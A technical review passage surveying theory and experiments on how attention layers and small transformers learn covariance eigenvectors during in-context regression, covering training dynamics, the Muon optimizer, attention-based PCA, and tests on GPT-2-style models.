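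Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, study this order with isotropic inputs, so token variance cannot explain any difference in how fast the model learns different directions. Each task comes from one of two equally likely families, whose subspaces share some directions. A shared direction has task variance in both families, so its average task variance is twice that of a direction in only one family.

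The analysis uses one head with full key and query matrices, both starting from a small multiple of the identity. The weights are therefore diagonal in the eigenvectors of S from the start, so the derivation is not evidence that training aligns them with those eigenvectors. If α is the initial size of the weights, and p and r are the query's strengths along a shared and an unshared direction, then early in training p grows at twice the relative rate of r, which gives r ≈ √(αp).

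This square root separates the two groups sharply. In one simulation by Kwon and colleagues, α is 0.005 and the families share six of ten directions. According to the approximation, when the model has learned the shared directions, its response along the others is about 0.7 per cent of the final value. The model then learns the remaining directions quickly, as happened in heads with several keys and queries. The first stage takes time proportional to 1/α, while the second takes time proportional only to log(1/α).

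The paper compares this mixture with a single family that covers the same directions with equal variance. For small initial weights, it estimates that the mixture multiplies the length of the long first stage by (1 + κ)/(1 + √κ), where κ is the fraction of directions that the families share. The largest reduction, about 17 per cent, occurs at κ ≈ 0.17. The estimate assumes that the square-root relation holds until the model has learned the shared directions.

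Simulations support this order. Kwon and colleagues trained linear attention on 15-dimensional inputs, using two eight-dimensional task families that shared four directions. Test error dropped first for tasks in the shared subspace and soon afterwards for the rest. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on a mixture of ordinary linear regression and sparse regression, in which five of ten coordinates had no effect. The model learned the sparse tasks first and improved on ordinary regression shortly afterwards.

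At convergence, only the combined span of the task families matters. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for long prompts, the optimal linear model handles any task in this span, including tasks that belong to neither family. If the test subspace is tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the model's error is q sin²θ plus the label noise, where q is the dimension of the span. For q = 10 and θ = 45°, the error before label noise is 5 out of a target variance of 10. The projection formula gives the same answer, since the model discards the part of w outside the span.

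Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, derive the projection differently. They use isotropic inputs in D dimensions and task vectors confined to an r-dimensional subspace, and train merged weights on prompts from a finite pool of tasks. Their replica calculation, for large D, splits the prediction into a systematic part and two noise terms. With enough data and tasks, and long training prompts, the systematic part estimates the task vector w from the examples and projects that estimate onto the task subspace. One noise term grows when the estimate is unlike the tasks in the pool, and the other grows when part of the estimate lies outside the subspace.

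They also found that training with perfect information about each task can make a model worse. In a simulation with 40 dimensions and 60 tasks, they replaced each prompt's estimate of w with w itself, as if the prompt were infinitely long. This model did worse on new tasks than models trained on finite prompts, whose error fell as the prompts got longer. As in the second counterexample, finite prompts put noise outside the task subspace, and the model learns to suppress it. Without that noise, training leaves the random initial weights there unchanged.

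### Limited tasks and limited data

A finite pool of tasks has its own covariance, which can differ greatly from that of the distribution the tasks were drawn from. If the pool holds fewer tasks than the subspace has dimensions, it spans only part of that subspace. Takanami and colleagues show that the model's behaviour changes when the number of distinct tasks equals r, the dimension of the subspace.

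Their formulas for long training prompts without label noise show that the effect can be large. One example has 40 dimensions, a pool of 20 tasks, 6,400 training prompts and test prompts of 160 examples, with error scaled so that always answering zero gives 1. If the pool tasks are drawn from a ten-dimensional subspace, the error is about 0.08 on both pool tasks and new tasks from that subspace, but 0.89 on tasks from the full space. If they are drawn from all 40 dimensions, the error is 0.15 on pool tasks and 0.73 on new ones. In the second case the model has learned the span of the pool's 20 task vectors, so another random pool would have given it different directions.

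Takanami and colleagues also trained a one-layer softmax model with 20-dimensional inputs. Its errors on pool tasks and on new tasks from the same subspace fell as the subspace shrank, as the linear theory predicts. The sharp transition did not appear, but they did not test the very long prompts where the theory predicts it most clearly.

The task pool also matters in the work of Gu and colleagues. Their inputs are isotropic and the distribution behind the pool favours no task direction, yet the covariance of the finite pool appears explicitly in the learned matrix. A small pool favours some directions by chance, depending on which tasks were drawn. As the pool grows, its covariance approaches a multiple of the identity and this effect fades.

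Too few training prompts can produce spurious directions even if every prompt has a new task. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* studies isotropic inputs and tasks with a finite number P of training prompts. It fixes the value weights and trains only a merged key-query matrix. The prediction is therefore linear in the trained weights, and gradient flow has an exact solution in which each independent combination of weights approaches its final value exponentially. There is no initial plateau or sequence of heads to explain.

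With unlimited data and long prompts, ideal learning in this model would give a matrix proportional to the identity. The paper compares the trained matrix with this ideal using cosine similarity, which is low when the number of prompts, P, is small, then rises and levels off as P grows. For ten-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt, training on ten prompts drove the training loss almost to zero while the test loss rose. With 100 prompts, the test loss fell steadily.

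The theory also gives the spread of learning speeds caused by finite data. In a simplified version with D² trained weights and no weight decay, D² − P combinations of weights receive no gradient when the number of training prompts, P, is smaller than D². Even with 4D² prompts, the formula for large D gives speeds from 0.25 to 2.25 times their average. The fastest combinations thus learn nine times as fast as the slowest, although unlimited data would make all the speeds equal. Preferred directions in such a matrix would therefore reflect the training sample, and retraining on fresh prompts would show whether they persist.

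### Isotropic inputs with a low-dimensional target

In the reverse counterexample, there are features to learn but the input covariance has no leading eigenvector. *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) gave an early proof for nonlinear tasks. The inputs have d independent coordinates, each with variance 1. Each label is a polynomial of the input's component along one task direction, plus noise. Both the polynomial and the direction change from prompt to prompt, but every direction lies in the same r-dimensional subspace, with r much smaller than d.

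The input covariance contains no information about this subspace, because rotating the subspace would not change the distribution of the inputs. The matrix ΛSΛ also has no direct counterpart here, because Oko and colleagues require polynomials with no linear part, which makes the average of y times x tend to zero in a long prompt. If the polynomial has a quadratic part, the task direction can still be recovered from the average of y times xxᵀ, which combines labels with products of input coordinates.

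Their model places a layer of nonlinear neurons, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), before linear attention. Training first updates the neurons' input weights with a single gradient step. To leading order, the expected gradient for each neuron is proportional to the projection of its initial weight vector onto the task subspace, so one large step with suitable weight decay aligns the neurons with that subspace. Training then fits the attention matrix, which uses the examples to estimate the coefficients of the current polynomial in the r relevant dimensions.

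Because the trained model stores the subspace, it needs fewer examples in its prompt. A method that uses only the prompt needs a number of examples at least proportional to d, while the trained model needs a number that depends on r and the degree of the polynomial, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on d moves to training, where the required number of tasks grows as a power of d.

Oko and colleagues tested the prediction on a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 22.3 million parameters. With r fixed at 8, the error curves for d = 16, 32 and 64 were nearly identical. With d fixed, the model needed more examples as r increased from 2 to 4 to 8. Kernel regression and a two-layer network, each trained on the prompt alone, got markedly worse as d increased. These results are strong behavioural evidence that GPT-2 had learned the subspace, but unlike the proof for the simpler model, they do not show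 where it is in the weights.

Later work has kept the isotropic inputs and varied the learner. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) updates the MLP on the examples in each test prompt and proves that the error goes to zero as the prompt gets longer. This is not in-context learning in the strict sense, because the weights change at test time. Gu and colleagues instead let the task direction vary over all d dimensions and require a polynomial or other function with some linear part. When attention acts on the raw inputs and is followed by a learned nonlinear function, the model needs a number of examples proportional to d, because the tasks share no small subspace for it to store.

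### Muon removes the sequence of heads

Everything so far concerns gradient descent or the optimum it approaches. Muon, a newer optimizer used to train language models such as DeepSeek-V4, changes the path that training takes by making all nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update approximately equal to 1, while keeping the singular directions. A direction with a small gradient then moves about as fast as one with a large gradient.

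*To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses a simplified version, spectral gradient flow, for linear attention on the standard task with S = I. It collects the keys, the queries and the value weights of all heads into three matrices. It also assumes that there is one head per dimension and that each head starts aligned with a different eigenvector, with equal and very small weights. The spectral update then replaces the growth rate that gradient flow gives each value weight vⱼ with 1, until vⱼ³ reaches the final gain gⱼ:

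vⱼ(t) = min(t, gⱼ^(1/3)).

All heads therefore grow together, and there are no plateaus. For long prompts, the finishing time is proportional to λⱼ^(−1/3), compared with 1/λⱼ² under gradient flow for equal starting weights. In the earlier example, with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the heads finish at times 1.31, 1.43, 1.61 and 1.95. The last head takes 1.5 times as long as the first, compared with 16 times as long under gradient flow.

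The finishing times still weakly follow the variance order. When the first head finishes, the model recovers 90 per cent of the task weights along the leading eigenvector and 68, 45 and 23 per cent along the other three. Stopping training early therefore no longer gives regression on the leading eigenvectors alone.

By the same argument, the order in the first counterexample reverses again. With Λ = diag(4, 1), S = diag(0.04, 1) and long prompts, the final gains are 0.25 and 1, so the heads finish at times 0.63 and 1. The leading eigenvector comes first under spectral gradient flow but second under gradient flow, although the data and the final solution are the same. Equalising the updates removes the effect of ΛSΛ on speed, so the order depends only on how far each weight has to move.

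The assumption that heads start out aligned matters more with Muon than with gradient descent. Under gradient descent, uneven growth turns the heads towards the eigenvectors. *To Use or not to Use Muon* points out that spectral updates don't have this effect, because they make growth equal along all eigenvectors. The derivation therefore predicts how fast aligned heads would grow, but gives no reason to expect heads to be aligned in a model trained with Muon.

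The paper's simulations drop the assumption and start from small random weights. In two and three dimensions, gradient descent trained the heads one at a time, while spectral updates or Muon trained them all together. With 20 heads for a two-dimensional task, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task required, while spectral gradient descent activated all 20. The heads also grew together when the simulation used the full attention matrices, although this changes the exact trajectory under spectral updates.

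Another experiment used a two-layer softmax transformer with two heads per layer. Each sequence moved around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. The models trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and were tested on steps of −2. The model trained with stochastic gradient descent predicted the −2 sequences nearly as well as those with step 2, and relied more on one head than the other. The model trained with Muon used its heads more equally and predicted the −2 sequences poorly.

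This difference in generalization was fragile. Stochastic gradient descent also failed on the new step when the model had layer normalisation or MLPs, or was trained with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models. Adam, another standard optimizer, failed in the original setting. The numbers in the cycle all occur equally often, so the experiment concerns how heads divide up a task and does not test the order of high-variance and low-variance directions in a softmax model.

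## Attention that estimates the main direction of its own prompt

In the regression models, the labels helped determine which directions training selected. Without labels, the covariance of the tokens is the only structure left to learn. *Attention-based PCA* (Maulen-Soto and Boyer, 2026) proves that a simple softmax head trained to reconstruct its own tokens learns the leading eigenvector and no other. Training stores that direction in the weights, which is different from finding it anew in each prompt, and a single prompt may be too short to reveal it.

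### A head that reconstructs its tokens

Each prompt has N tokens drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Λ. The head has one trainable vector μ, which serves as both key and query, and it uses the tokens as values. For a token x, the head gives each token xₖ in the prompt the score c(μ·x)(μ·xₖ), where c is a fixed positive constant. Its output is the average of the prompt's tokens, weighted by the softmax of these scores. The loss is the mean squared distance between x and this output.

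For long prompts the average has a simple form. Multiplying a normal density by exp(p·x) moves its mean from 0 to Λp and leaves its covariance unchanged. Here p = c(μ·x)μ, so the output tends to

cΛμ(μ·x).

The output depends on x only through μ·x and always lies along Λμ. Expanding the squared error gives

loss = tr Λ − 2cb + c²ab, where a = μᵀΛμ and b = μᵀΛ²μ.

At any nonzero μ where the gradient is zero, (ca − 2)Λμ + cbμ = 0, so Λμ is a multiple of μ. The stationary points are therefore μ = 0 and ±eⱼ/√(cλⱼ), one pair for each eigenvector eⱼ. At both points in a pair, the head projects x onto eⱼ, and the loss is tr Λ − λⱼ. With the eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from the regression example, the four losses are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

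Only the first of these points is stable. Adding a small component εeᵢ to another eigenvector eⱼ changes the loss by cλᵢ(λⱼ − λᵢ)ε², which is negative whenever eᵢ has more variance than eⱼ. Every eigenvector except the leading one is therefore a saddle, where the loss falls towards directions of higher variance, and μ = 0 is a local maximum. If the eigenvalues are distinct, gradient flow from almost any starting point converges to e₁ or −e₁.

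Each component at first grows at a rate proportional to its squared variance, as in linear regression. Maulen-Soto and Boyer also show that a change of variables turns the training equation into a variant of Oja's flow, a classical method for finding the leading eigenvector from a stream of data. The last stage is slow when the top two eigenvalues are close. Its rate is 0.06c for the four eigenvalues above, but falls to 0.0078c if the second eigenvalue is raised from 0.3 to 0.39.

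In the long-prompt limit, this head's key aligns with e₁, the direction of highest variance. The head also uses only that direction, since changing x along any other eigenvector leaves the output unchanged.

### The objective and the single key

This outcome is largely due to the design of the problem. Principal component analysis finds the low-rank projection that reconstructs the data with the smallest squared error, and the head has the same objective. Each direction it drops adds squared error equal to the variance along that direction.

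The head favours one direction because of the rank restriction. If the product of its key and query matrices could be any d × d matrix M, the long-prompt output would be cΛMx, and setting M = Λ⁻¹/c would reproduce every token perfectly without favouring any direction. Letting the key and query differ would not change the result, because the best rank-one M is still a multiple of e₁e₁ᵀ. With R keys and queries, the best solution keeps the R leading eigenvectors.

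Changing the loss can change which direction the best head uses. If Λ = diag(4, 1) and errors in the second coordinate count nine times as much as errors in the first, keeping e₁ leaves a weighted error of 9, while keeping e₂ leaves 4. The best head therefore uses e₂, the direction with lower variance. As with the task covariance in regression, variance alone determines the best direction only when the objective weights all directions equally.

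The head also does not find the second eigenvector, e₂, by itself. Maulen-Soto and Boyer obtain it by first learning e₁ and then restricting μ to directions perpendicular to e₁. They can repeat this for later eigenvectors, but the experimenter imposes the constraint.

### Finite prompts

With a finite prompt, the softmax average is noisy and the exact formula for the loss no longer holds. Maulen-Soto and Boyer prove that, as the prompt grows, the loss and its first two derivatives converge to their limiting values on any bounded region. For long enough prompts, the loss in that region therefore still has one maximum, several saddles and two minima, each slightly displaced. Gradient flow from a generic starting point reaches a minimum close to ±e₁/√(cλ₁).

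The proof gives little idea of how long a prompt must be for the output distribution to come close to the long-prompt one. For a head with μ set to its ideal value, the bound on the squared distance between the two distributions scales as N^(−1/145)(1 + ln N)^(144/145). This expression rises with N until prompts reach about 10⁶² tokens, far beyond any practical length. Maulen-Soto and Boyer observe much faster convergence in their simulations.

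Linear attention is simpler. Its loss has an exact formula for every N. The global minima lie exactly along ±e₁ even for short prompts, and only the length of μ at the minima depends on N.

The simulations used random covariance matrices and stochastic gradient descent. With 100 tokens per prompt, the softmax head turned towards the leading eigenvector, somewhat more slowly and noisily than a head trained on the long-prompt formula. A linear head also turned towards the leading eigenvector in five dimensions with six tokens per prompt. In a separate test with prompts of 3 to 50 tokens, final alignment improved with prompt length for both softmax and linear attention.

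Alignment fell as the dimension d rose from 3 to 100. Maulen-Soto and Boyer attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a principal component in high dimensions. But these runs used exact formulas for the loss, and its minima lie along e₁ in every dimension. Unfinished training is a more likely cause, since every run had 5,000 steps and the step size shrank as 1/d².

### Stored directions and prompt-specific directions

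So far every prompt has had the same covariance, and the head has learned its leading eigenvector in training. The head keeps using that eigenvector when the covariance changes. Suppose it trains on Λ = diag(9, 1) and then receives long prompts with covariance diag(1, 9). It still projects tokens onto the first axis, and its output is only a ninth of the token's first coordinate. Its error is 9.8, compared with 10 for a head that always outputs zero and 1 for a head retrained on the new covariance.

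The head adapts only partly when the covariance is rotated. If the test covariance has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the output lies along (5, 4), which has a squared cosine of 0.99 with the new leading eigenvector. The output direction adapts because the attention average contains the new covariance. But the head still measures tokens along the old axis, and its error is 3.4, compared with a best possible error of 1.

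Maulen-Soto and Boyer move closer to in-context learning by drawing a new covariance for each prompt from a Wishart distribution, meaning that each covariance is the sum of the outer products of n random vectors. These vectors have covariance ξ²I + θvvᵀ, where the unit vector v is the "spike", the direction with the most variance. In the limit of long prompts, with n at least d, the only minima are two multiples of v, and every stationary point perpendicular to v is a saddle. The same holds for finite prompts that are long enough. In simulations with d = 5, ξ = 1, θ = 2 and n = 10, the head converged to v.

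But all these prompts share v, so the weights can store it. A prompt's own leading eigenvector generally differs from v, and the head does not learn to use that eigenvector instead of v.

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) studies prompts with no shared direction. Each prompt contains clean tokens from a random subspace and one noisy token, which the model must denoise. The subspace changes with every prompt and has no preferred orientation, so the token covariance over the whole training distribution is isotropic. In 16 dimensions, with eight-dimensional subspaces and 500 tokens per prompt, linear attention learned key-query and value matrices close to multiples of the identity. The product of their scales was 0.327, close to the theoretical optimum of 1/3.

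These weights align with no particular direction, yet the output depends on the eight leading eigenvectors of each context covariance. Searching the weights for these eigenvectors would not reveal this dependence. The mechanism works because the clean tokens have equal variance in every direction of their subspace and none outside it. Multiplying by their covariance therefore projects onto the subspace, up to scale.

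### Reading a covariance without selecting an eigenvector

Most covariance matrices are not scaled projections. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, describe what softmax attention computes from a long prompt more generally. Their tokens can depend on one another, provided that their statistics do not drift along the prompt and that distant tokens become nearly independent in the sense of ergodic averages. The distribution must be elliptical, meaning a linear transformation of a rotationally symmetric one. For key, query and value matrices K, Q and V, the output for a token x then tends to a positive multiple of

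VΛKᵀQx.

The multiple can depend on x but does not affect the direction. The PCA head is a special case where V is the identity and KᵀQ is proportional to μμᵀ.

Xu and Fang also bound the squared error of the average for a fixed query by a constant times tr(Λ)/N, with an extra factor for dependence between tokens. The bound requires light-tailed tokens and attention scores with a variance of at most 1. In the trained PCA head, the scores for a token have standard deviation |z|, where z is the token's standardised component along e₁, so the variance condition holds for about 68 per cent of tokens. For the rest, softmax can concentrate on a few extreme tokens, which helps explain why a bound averaged over all tokens is so much weaker.

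The theorem applies to any fixed weights, so it cannot show which directions training selects. The output also depends on the whole covariance matrix Λ. If the weight matrices are identities, the output is proportional to Λx. With Λ = diag(9, 1), this multiplies each component of x by its variance, so the token (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and the token (0, 1) stays the same. A head that projected onto the leading eigenvector would output (1, 0) and (0, 0), up to scale.

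In their regression application, Xu and Fang construct weights that make each layer perform one step of gradient descent on the examples. With a step size of 0.1 and eigenvalues of 9 and 1, one step recovers 90 per cent of the task weight along the leading eigenvector and 10 per cent along the other. Eight steps recover almost 100 per cent along the leading eigenvector and 57 per cent along the other. Here too, the model recovers high-variance directions first but uses both directions when it has more layers.

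Repeated multiplication by Λ, known as the power method, can isolate the leading eigenvector. If a vector has equal components along the four eigenvectors with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, one multiplication raises its squared cosine with e₁ from 0.25 to 0.53, and five raise it to 0.95. *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer that approximates this method, using 2τ + 4k + 1 layers for τ iterations and k eigenvectors. The construction subtracts each eigenvector's contribution before estimating the next.

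He and colleagues also trained a 12-layer transformer to output the first four eigenvectors of a prompt's covariance. On synthetic data, the average cosine similarities between its outputs and the true eigenvectors were 0.95, 0.86, 0.73 and 0.45. So a transformer can learn to extract at least the first few eigenvectors from a new prompt. But the training labels were the eigenvectors themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary in-context learning leads to this computation.

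### How long a prompt must be

Even a perfect eigenvector calculation gives only the leading eigenvector of the context covariance Λ̂. Suppose the tokens have covariance I + θvvᵀ, so the variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every other direction. If d and N are both large and γ = d/N, the leading eigenvector v̂ of Λ̂ satisfies

(v̂·v)² → (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ) if θ > √γ, and 0 otherwise.

*Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model* (Paul, 2007) studies this kind of model for normally distributed data. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) derives the threshold and the formula for a single spike, including when there are more dimensions than samples. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) gives a proof for several spikes and for data that need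 not be normal.

The threshold exists because noise alone produces directions with high sample variance. With no spike, every direction has a true variance of 1, but the largest eigenvalue of Λ̂ is about (1 + √γ)², which is 5.8 for d = 100 and N = 50. A spike with θ = 3 has a true variance of 4 and produces a sample eigenvalue of about 6.7, just large enough to stand out. The squared cosine between v̂ and v is then (1 − 2/9)/(1 + 2/3) = 7/15, or about 0.47. This is far above the 0.01 expected from a random direction, but v̂ is still about 47 degrees from v.

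The same spike gives the following values for other prompt lengths.

| Tokens N | γ = d/N | Squared cosine of v̂ with v |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

The threshold is sharp only in the limit of large d and N. In finite samples, Nadler finds that v̂ can still suddenly lose its relation to v when the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds the eigenvalue from the spike. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that when d/N tends to zero, the threshold disappears and every spike is detectable.

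Close eigenvalues cause errors even in low dimensions. For normally distributed tokens and fixed d, the estimate of eᵢ has an expected squared component along eⱼ of about λᵢλⱼ/(N(λᵢ − λⱼ)²), the low-dimensional form of a result from Johnstone and Yang. With eigenvalues of 9 and 1 and ten tokens, this is 0.014. With eigenvalues of 0.4 and 0.3 and 32 tokens, it is 0.375, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate and suggests that the prompt barely distinguishes the two eigenvectors. The regression model with these eigenvalues and 32 examples per prompt could still learn the two eigenvectors separately, because training averages over many prompts.

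Short prompts can therefore help to distinguish whether a model has stored a direction or estimates it from the prompt. With d = 100 and θ = 3, the leading eigenvector of a ten-token prompt contains almost no information about v. If a model still relies on v in such prompts, it is not getting v from that eigenvector, and if v was the same throughout training, the model probably gets it from its weights.

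## Experiments on small transformers trained for regression

The exact results so far mostly describe a single attention layer, and the most detailed of them leave out softmax. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) names architecture and optimization as two reasons findings from simplified models may not transfer to standard transformers. Experiments on small softmax models reproduce the stepwise loss curves and the final inverse covariance, but give much less evidence that individual keys align with eigenvectors. In deeper models, the most prominent directions researchers have found are internal ones, which the input covariance doesn't determine.

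### One layer with softmax

For long prompts, a softmax head with key k, query q and value weight v makes the same prediction as a linear head with the same weights. As with the PCA head, the softmax average of the inputs tends to Λk(q·x_q), so the output tends to v(w·Λk)(q·x_q), which is also the limit for linear attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* extends this comparison to training when the initial weights are small and have a block structure that training preserves.

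In shorter prompts, softmax adds an unwanted term. When the scores are small, the head's output is roughly a linear head's output plus v times the average label in the prompt. The average label carries no information about the query and has variance tr(Λ)/N. Several heads can cancel this term if their value weights sum to zero. They can do so without losing the linear term, because a head with negative v whose key and query point in opposite directions can contribute the same matrix vkqᵀ as one with positive v.

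Zhang and colleagues added softmax to their main simulations and trained each model from six random starting points. With merged keys and queries, the loss fell in one abrupt drop. With separate rank-one keys and queries, it fell in several drops, with much slower progress in between. Both results match the linear models. But for softmax they report only loss curves, not how closely the keys align with eigenvectors. Stepwise loss doesn't settle whether they align, since in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, softmax heads learned eigenvectors in order of variance while each head held a mixture of them.

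These simulations compute the loss only for the final query, whereas practical transformers usually train on a prediction at every position. Zhang and colleagues show that for linear attention, training at every position only replaces 1/N in the formulas with its average over prompt lengths. For lengths from 1 to 31 the average is 0.13, equivalent to every prompt having about eight examples. With eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the fully trained model recovers 69 per cent of the task weight along the leading eigenvector and 41 per cent along the last. The simulated loss still falls in steps, at the heights the revised formula predicts.

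### Changing the input covariance

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* comes closer to a direct test, because it trains softmax models on two input covariances and inspects the weights. The models have two heads with full key and query matrices, and each prompt contains 40 examples with five-dimensional inputs. With isotropic inputs, the key-query matrix becomes 0.127 times the identity in one head and −0.127 times the identity in the other. The value weights are about 3.5 and −3.5, so the average label cancels.

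The scores in this model have a standard deviation of only about 0.28, and the exponential is nearly linear over that range. The two heads together multiply β by 2 × 0.127 × 3.5 = 0.89. The formula for linear attention gives 0.87 for noiseless labels, so the softmax model has learned almost the same solution.

In the second experiment, coordinates i and j have covariance 0.5^|i−j|. This matrix has eigenvalues of about 2.26, 1.23, 0.69, 0.46 and 0.36. The heads again take opposite signs, but their key-query matrices are no longer diagonal. They resemble the inverse covariance, except that they have small values two places off the diagonal, where the exact inverse has zeros. The regularized inverse that is optimal for finite prompts also has small values there. The paper proves that this regularized inverse is optimal for linear predictors of this form, but only conjectures that softmax training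 reaches it.

If the conjecture is right, the trained matrix has the same eigenvectors as the token covariance but in reverse order of strength, as in linear attention at convergence. Without label noise, the matrix's strength would be 0.41 along the covariance's leading eigenvector and 2.02 along its weakest.

Changing the covariance changed the weights, so the experiment is good evidence that softmax training stores information about Λ. But the tasks favour no direction in either case, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a direction's variance from that of its usefulness. It also doesn't support matching heads with eigenvectors, because each head's matrix acts on all five dimensions and the two heads differ mainly in sign.

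In another experiment in the same paper, the structure of the task determines which input coordinates the heads select. The inputs have six coordinates and each example has two labels. The first label depends on coordinates 1 to 4 and the second on coordinates 3 to 6. A model with one head gives larger weights to coordinates 3 and 4, which are useful for predicting both labels. With four or more heads, the heads divide into two groups, one for each label, and each group uses only the four coordinates its label depends on.

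*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) had already proved that each task similarly ends up with its own head in a single softmax layer, provided training begins from a special starting point. Training goes through a warm-up, a quick drop in the loss and then convergence. A sudden drop in a softmax model's loss can therefore come from heads dividing up tasks, without any ordering by variance.

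### Attention-only models with several layers

In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) looked for signs of stepwise learning in Anthropic's attention-only models with one to four layers. These are small language models, so nobody chose their input covariance. They took their measures from a linear model like the logistic one described earlier, whose weights are assumed to share the eigenvectors of Λ.

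The main measure is effective rank, which estimates how many directions a weight matrix uses substantially. If the singular values are sᵢ and pᵢ is each one's share of their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Effective rank is 4 for a matrix with four equal singular values and 1 for a matrix with only one nonzero singular value. In the linear theory, small random weights start with a fairly high effective rank, which falls when one direction outgrows the rest and rises again as the others catch up. Mainali and Teixeira also recompute effective rank without the singular values that appear to have converged first, so that later directions produce their own dips.

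In models with two or more layers, the effective rank dipped shortly before or around when in-context learning appeared. The dips were clearest in the query-key matrices, and the other curves reached their minima one after another. The one-layer model did not acquire in-context learning, and the effective rank of its output-value matrices rose steadily.

This timing fits stepwise learning but cannot show what the model learned at each step, because effective rank depends only on singular values. The matrices diag(9, 1) and diag(1, 9) both have effective rank 1.38, although one stretches the first axis more and the other stretches the second more. A model that learned its lowest-variance direction first would therefore produce the same dip.

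A second measure, subspace distance, does take direction into account. It compares a weight matrix M(t) at time t with the final matrix M(∞):

distance = min_A ‖A M(t) − M(∞)‖.

The minimum is over all square matrices A, so the distance is zero when the rows of M(t) span the rows of M(∞). This is true of any invertible M(t), even a random one, so the measure is informative only for low-rank matrices, such as the query-key product of a single head.

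Subspace distance fell and levelled off relatively early in training, often before in-context learning appeared or at about the same time. Mainali and Teixeira suggest that the models first learn the relevant directions and then adjust their strengths. But they found that in a model trained on modular arithmetic, the subspace settled when the test error fell, long after the training loss had converged.

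Both measures track the weights over time but do not compare them with the eigenvectors of any data. A low subspace distance means the weights already span their own final directions, which need not be the directions of highest variance. The study did not remove any of these directions, so it provides no evidence that the outputs depend on them.

### Skewed inputs at test time

Multi-layer transformers trained on regression allow cleaner tests because the experimenter chooses the covariance. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, whose setup later experiments followed, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-2-style model with 12 layers, eight heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters on isotropic inputs in 20 dimensions. The figures below are squared errors divided by 20, so a model that always outputs zero scores 1 on ordinary prompts. The trained model scored 0.02 with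 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

Garg and colleagues then tested the same model on inputs with a skewed covariance, whose eigenvectors had random orientations and whose i-th eigenvalue was proportional to 1/i². They kept the total variance at 20, so the eigenvalues ran from about 12.5 down to 0.03. The model matched least squares up to ten examples, after which its error stopped falling.

This test cannot distinguish between two explanations for a plateau at ten examples. The model may recover only the leading directions, since the first ten eigenvectors hold 97 per cent of the variance in the test. If so, it must find them in the prompt, because its training inputs had no leading eigenvectors. Or the model may handle unfamiliar scales badly, since the last ten directions have variances of about 0.1 or less, far below the value of 1 seen in training.

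The result does clearly rule out the one-layer mechanism. A linear attention layer trained on long isotropic prompts stores the identity matrix, so on the skewed inputs it would multiply the task weight along each eigenvector by the variance along that eigenvector. Its mean squared error would be more than 80 times the variance of the target. The 12-layer model must therefore correct for the context covariance at least partly from the prompt.

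Tests with rescaled inputs lead to the same conclusion. Doubling or tripling all inputs would give the linear layer, whose inverse is fixed, errors of 9 and 64 times the target variance. Garg and colleagues report errors of 0.043 and 0.58 for the transformer with 40 examples. The transformer's error on ordinary inputs is 0.0006, so it is still sensitive to scale, but much less than the linear layer.

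They also measured which directions in the query affect the output. With fewer than 20 examples, least squares can recover only the part of w in the span of the example inputs. The gradient of the transformer's prediction with respect to the query pointed almost exactly along that part. When the query was perpendicular to all the examples, the model's output was close to zero, as it should be. At least locally, the prompt determines which directions the model uses, so they differ between prompts.

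Model size and the training schedule both complicate comparisons with the theory. Larger models did considerably better on skewed inputs, even where their error on ordinary prompts had improved only slightly, so the plateau may partly reflect limited capacity. The usual training run also starts with inputs in only five coordinates and adds one more every 2,000 steps. While coordinates are being added, the experimenter decides which ones have variance, so any test of the order in which the model learns directions would have to remove this schedule. Without it, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply.

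### Training on a ten-dimensional subspace

Good performance on isotropic training data doesn't show how a model would treat directions it has never seen. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested this with a model of the same size and the same 20-dimensional task. They confined the training inputs to a random ten-dimensional subspace, while the task weights varied in all 20 dimensions. The token covariance therefore had ten eigenvalues of 1 and ten of 0.

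The transformer did well on new tasks with inputs from the training subspace, but its error was far higher when the inputs came from the perpendicular subspace. Least squares does equally well in both cases and needs only ten examples. The transformer also failed on inputs from the full space. Its error rose gradually as Hill and colleagues gradually moved the inputs from the training subspace to the perpendicular one. Training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference.

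Garg and colleagues found the opposite on a test that looks similar. Their model had an error of only 0.0014 with 20 examples when the inputs came from a random ten-dimensional subspace. The results differ because their model was trained on isotropic inputs, which cover every direction, including those in any subspace chosen later. In the restricted experiment, the training inputs had no variance in the perpendicular directions, so the first layer received almost no training signal about how to process them.

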